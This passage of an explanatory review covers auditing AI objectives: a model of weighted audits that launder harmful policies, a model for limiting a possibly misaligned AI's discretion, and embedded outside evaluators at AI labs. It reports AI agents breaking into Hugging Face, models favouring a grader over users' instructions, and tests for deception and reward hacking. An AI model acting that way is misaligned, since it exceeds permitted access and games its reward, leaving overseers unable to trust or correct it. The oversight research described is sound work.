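For example, suppose an action prevents 3 units of harm from deceit but causes 2 units from greed. The audit gives deceit a weight of 1 and greed a weight of 0.2, so it records a gain of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. If the villagers also give deceit a weight of 1 but give greed a weight of 2, the action changes their welfare by 3 − 4 = −1. Ten such actions would raise the audit's total by 26 and lower the villagers' welfare by 10.

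Lewis-Sandy measures the disagreement as the angle between the two sets of weights. An action's effects split into a part that the audit counts and a part at right angles to its weights, which it can't detect. The audit may approve harmful actions once the angle exceeds a critical value θ, given by

tan θ = size of the counted part / size of the undetected part.

In the example both parts are 2.55, so the critical angle is 45 degrees, but the actual angle is 52 degrees. If the action had caused only 1 unit of harm from greed, the critical angle would have been about 60 degrees and the village would have gained 1 point. The danger therefore depends on the available actions as well as the weights.

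The villagers in the model choose between the genies by comparing experiences. A badly weighted audit usually makes the second genie unattractive, so they don't adopt it and the failure is obvious. But if that genie is much more useful to the person making the wish, it can spread through the whole village while making everyone worse off on balance. Once everyone uses it, nobody has another genie to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake. Lewis-Sandy calls this laundering, because the audit makes a harmful policy look safe.

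For simplicity, the model assumes that shared resources never recover and that no regulator or outside expert can intervene. In practice, a developer could estimate people's weights through surveys or public deliberation, as Lewis-Sandy suggests, and compare them with the audit's weights one value at a time. Wang and Huang's distortion index makes a similar comparison for rewards.

### Limiting discretion when alignment is unknown

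Developers may not be able to tell whether a system has the right objective. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much freedom to give an AI in that situation. In their model, the AI selects patients for a treatment that helps some people by 1 point and harms others by 1 point. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients but can't verify the AI's choices within a group. An aligned AI picks the patients who will benefit, and a misaligned one picks those who will be harmed.

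The designer can limit the damage by fixing the share of each group that receives treatment or by restricting the information that the AI receives about each patient. Auditing the share is easy because it requires only counting.

Suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of a group, and the designer weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8.

| Plan | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
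|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 4/9 of patients, full information | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| Treat 1/6 of patients, restricted information | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

Under the restricted plan, the AI's information can show that the treatment is certain to work for a patient, but it can never lower the estimated chance of success below 1/3. This still lets an aligned AI choose patients who are certain to benefit, but it prevents a misaligned AI from identifying patients who are certain to suffer, so at least a third of those it chooses will benefit.

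The designer treats 1/6 of patients because that is the largest share for whom success could be certain while everyone else has a 1/3 chance. The average chance of success is then 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9, as required. Fudenberg and Liang prove that such a lopsided restriction is the best choice within a group. If the treatment usually works, the restriction instead allows conclusive evidence of harm but limits evidence of success.

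They also show that the designer should first delegate decisions to the AI in groups where the success rate is near 50%, because the average there gives the least guidance about whom to treat. In their example, the rates are 4/9 for patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 for those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 for older patients. A designer who becomes more worried about misalignment should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle group, and finally the youngest.

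This model's worst case is harsher than an ordinary reward model error, since a faulty score rarely leads a system to choose the worst option every time. The limits also restrict harm without helping auditors detect it. The health algorithm automatically selected a fixed 3% of patients, so an audit of the overall rate would have found nothing wrong, even though the algorithm passed over many of the sickest people.

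### Access for outside auditors

A developer's own auditors may share its assumptions, or its interest in a favourable result. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. It cites the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

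Companies began to give independent evaluators closer access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more details of the arrangement. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

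METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

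OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

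None of these projects announced a direct test of a reward model as its main aim, though two come close:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. One of its four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. Its earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions.
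- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This checks the company's ability to notice exploitation, but not the scores that encourage it.

Anthropic's commitment could extend to reward models. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he said they should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to the company to be a real check. Gyges notes that METR itself has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

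That last objection matters more for deterrence than for finding errors. An evaluator with good access can find a faulty reward even if the company can end the arrangement. But the deterrence condition includes a penalty, and an evaluator who can't impose one has to rely on publicity. Redactions weaken publicity most when the evidence is commercially sensitive, as details of a reward model could well be.

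An outside auditor would need access to the reward model and to outputs from several stages of training. The auditor would also need labels from people who had not labelled the original training data, since Bakshi and Bose's robot did better when a second person checked the reward model's errors.
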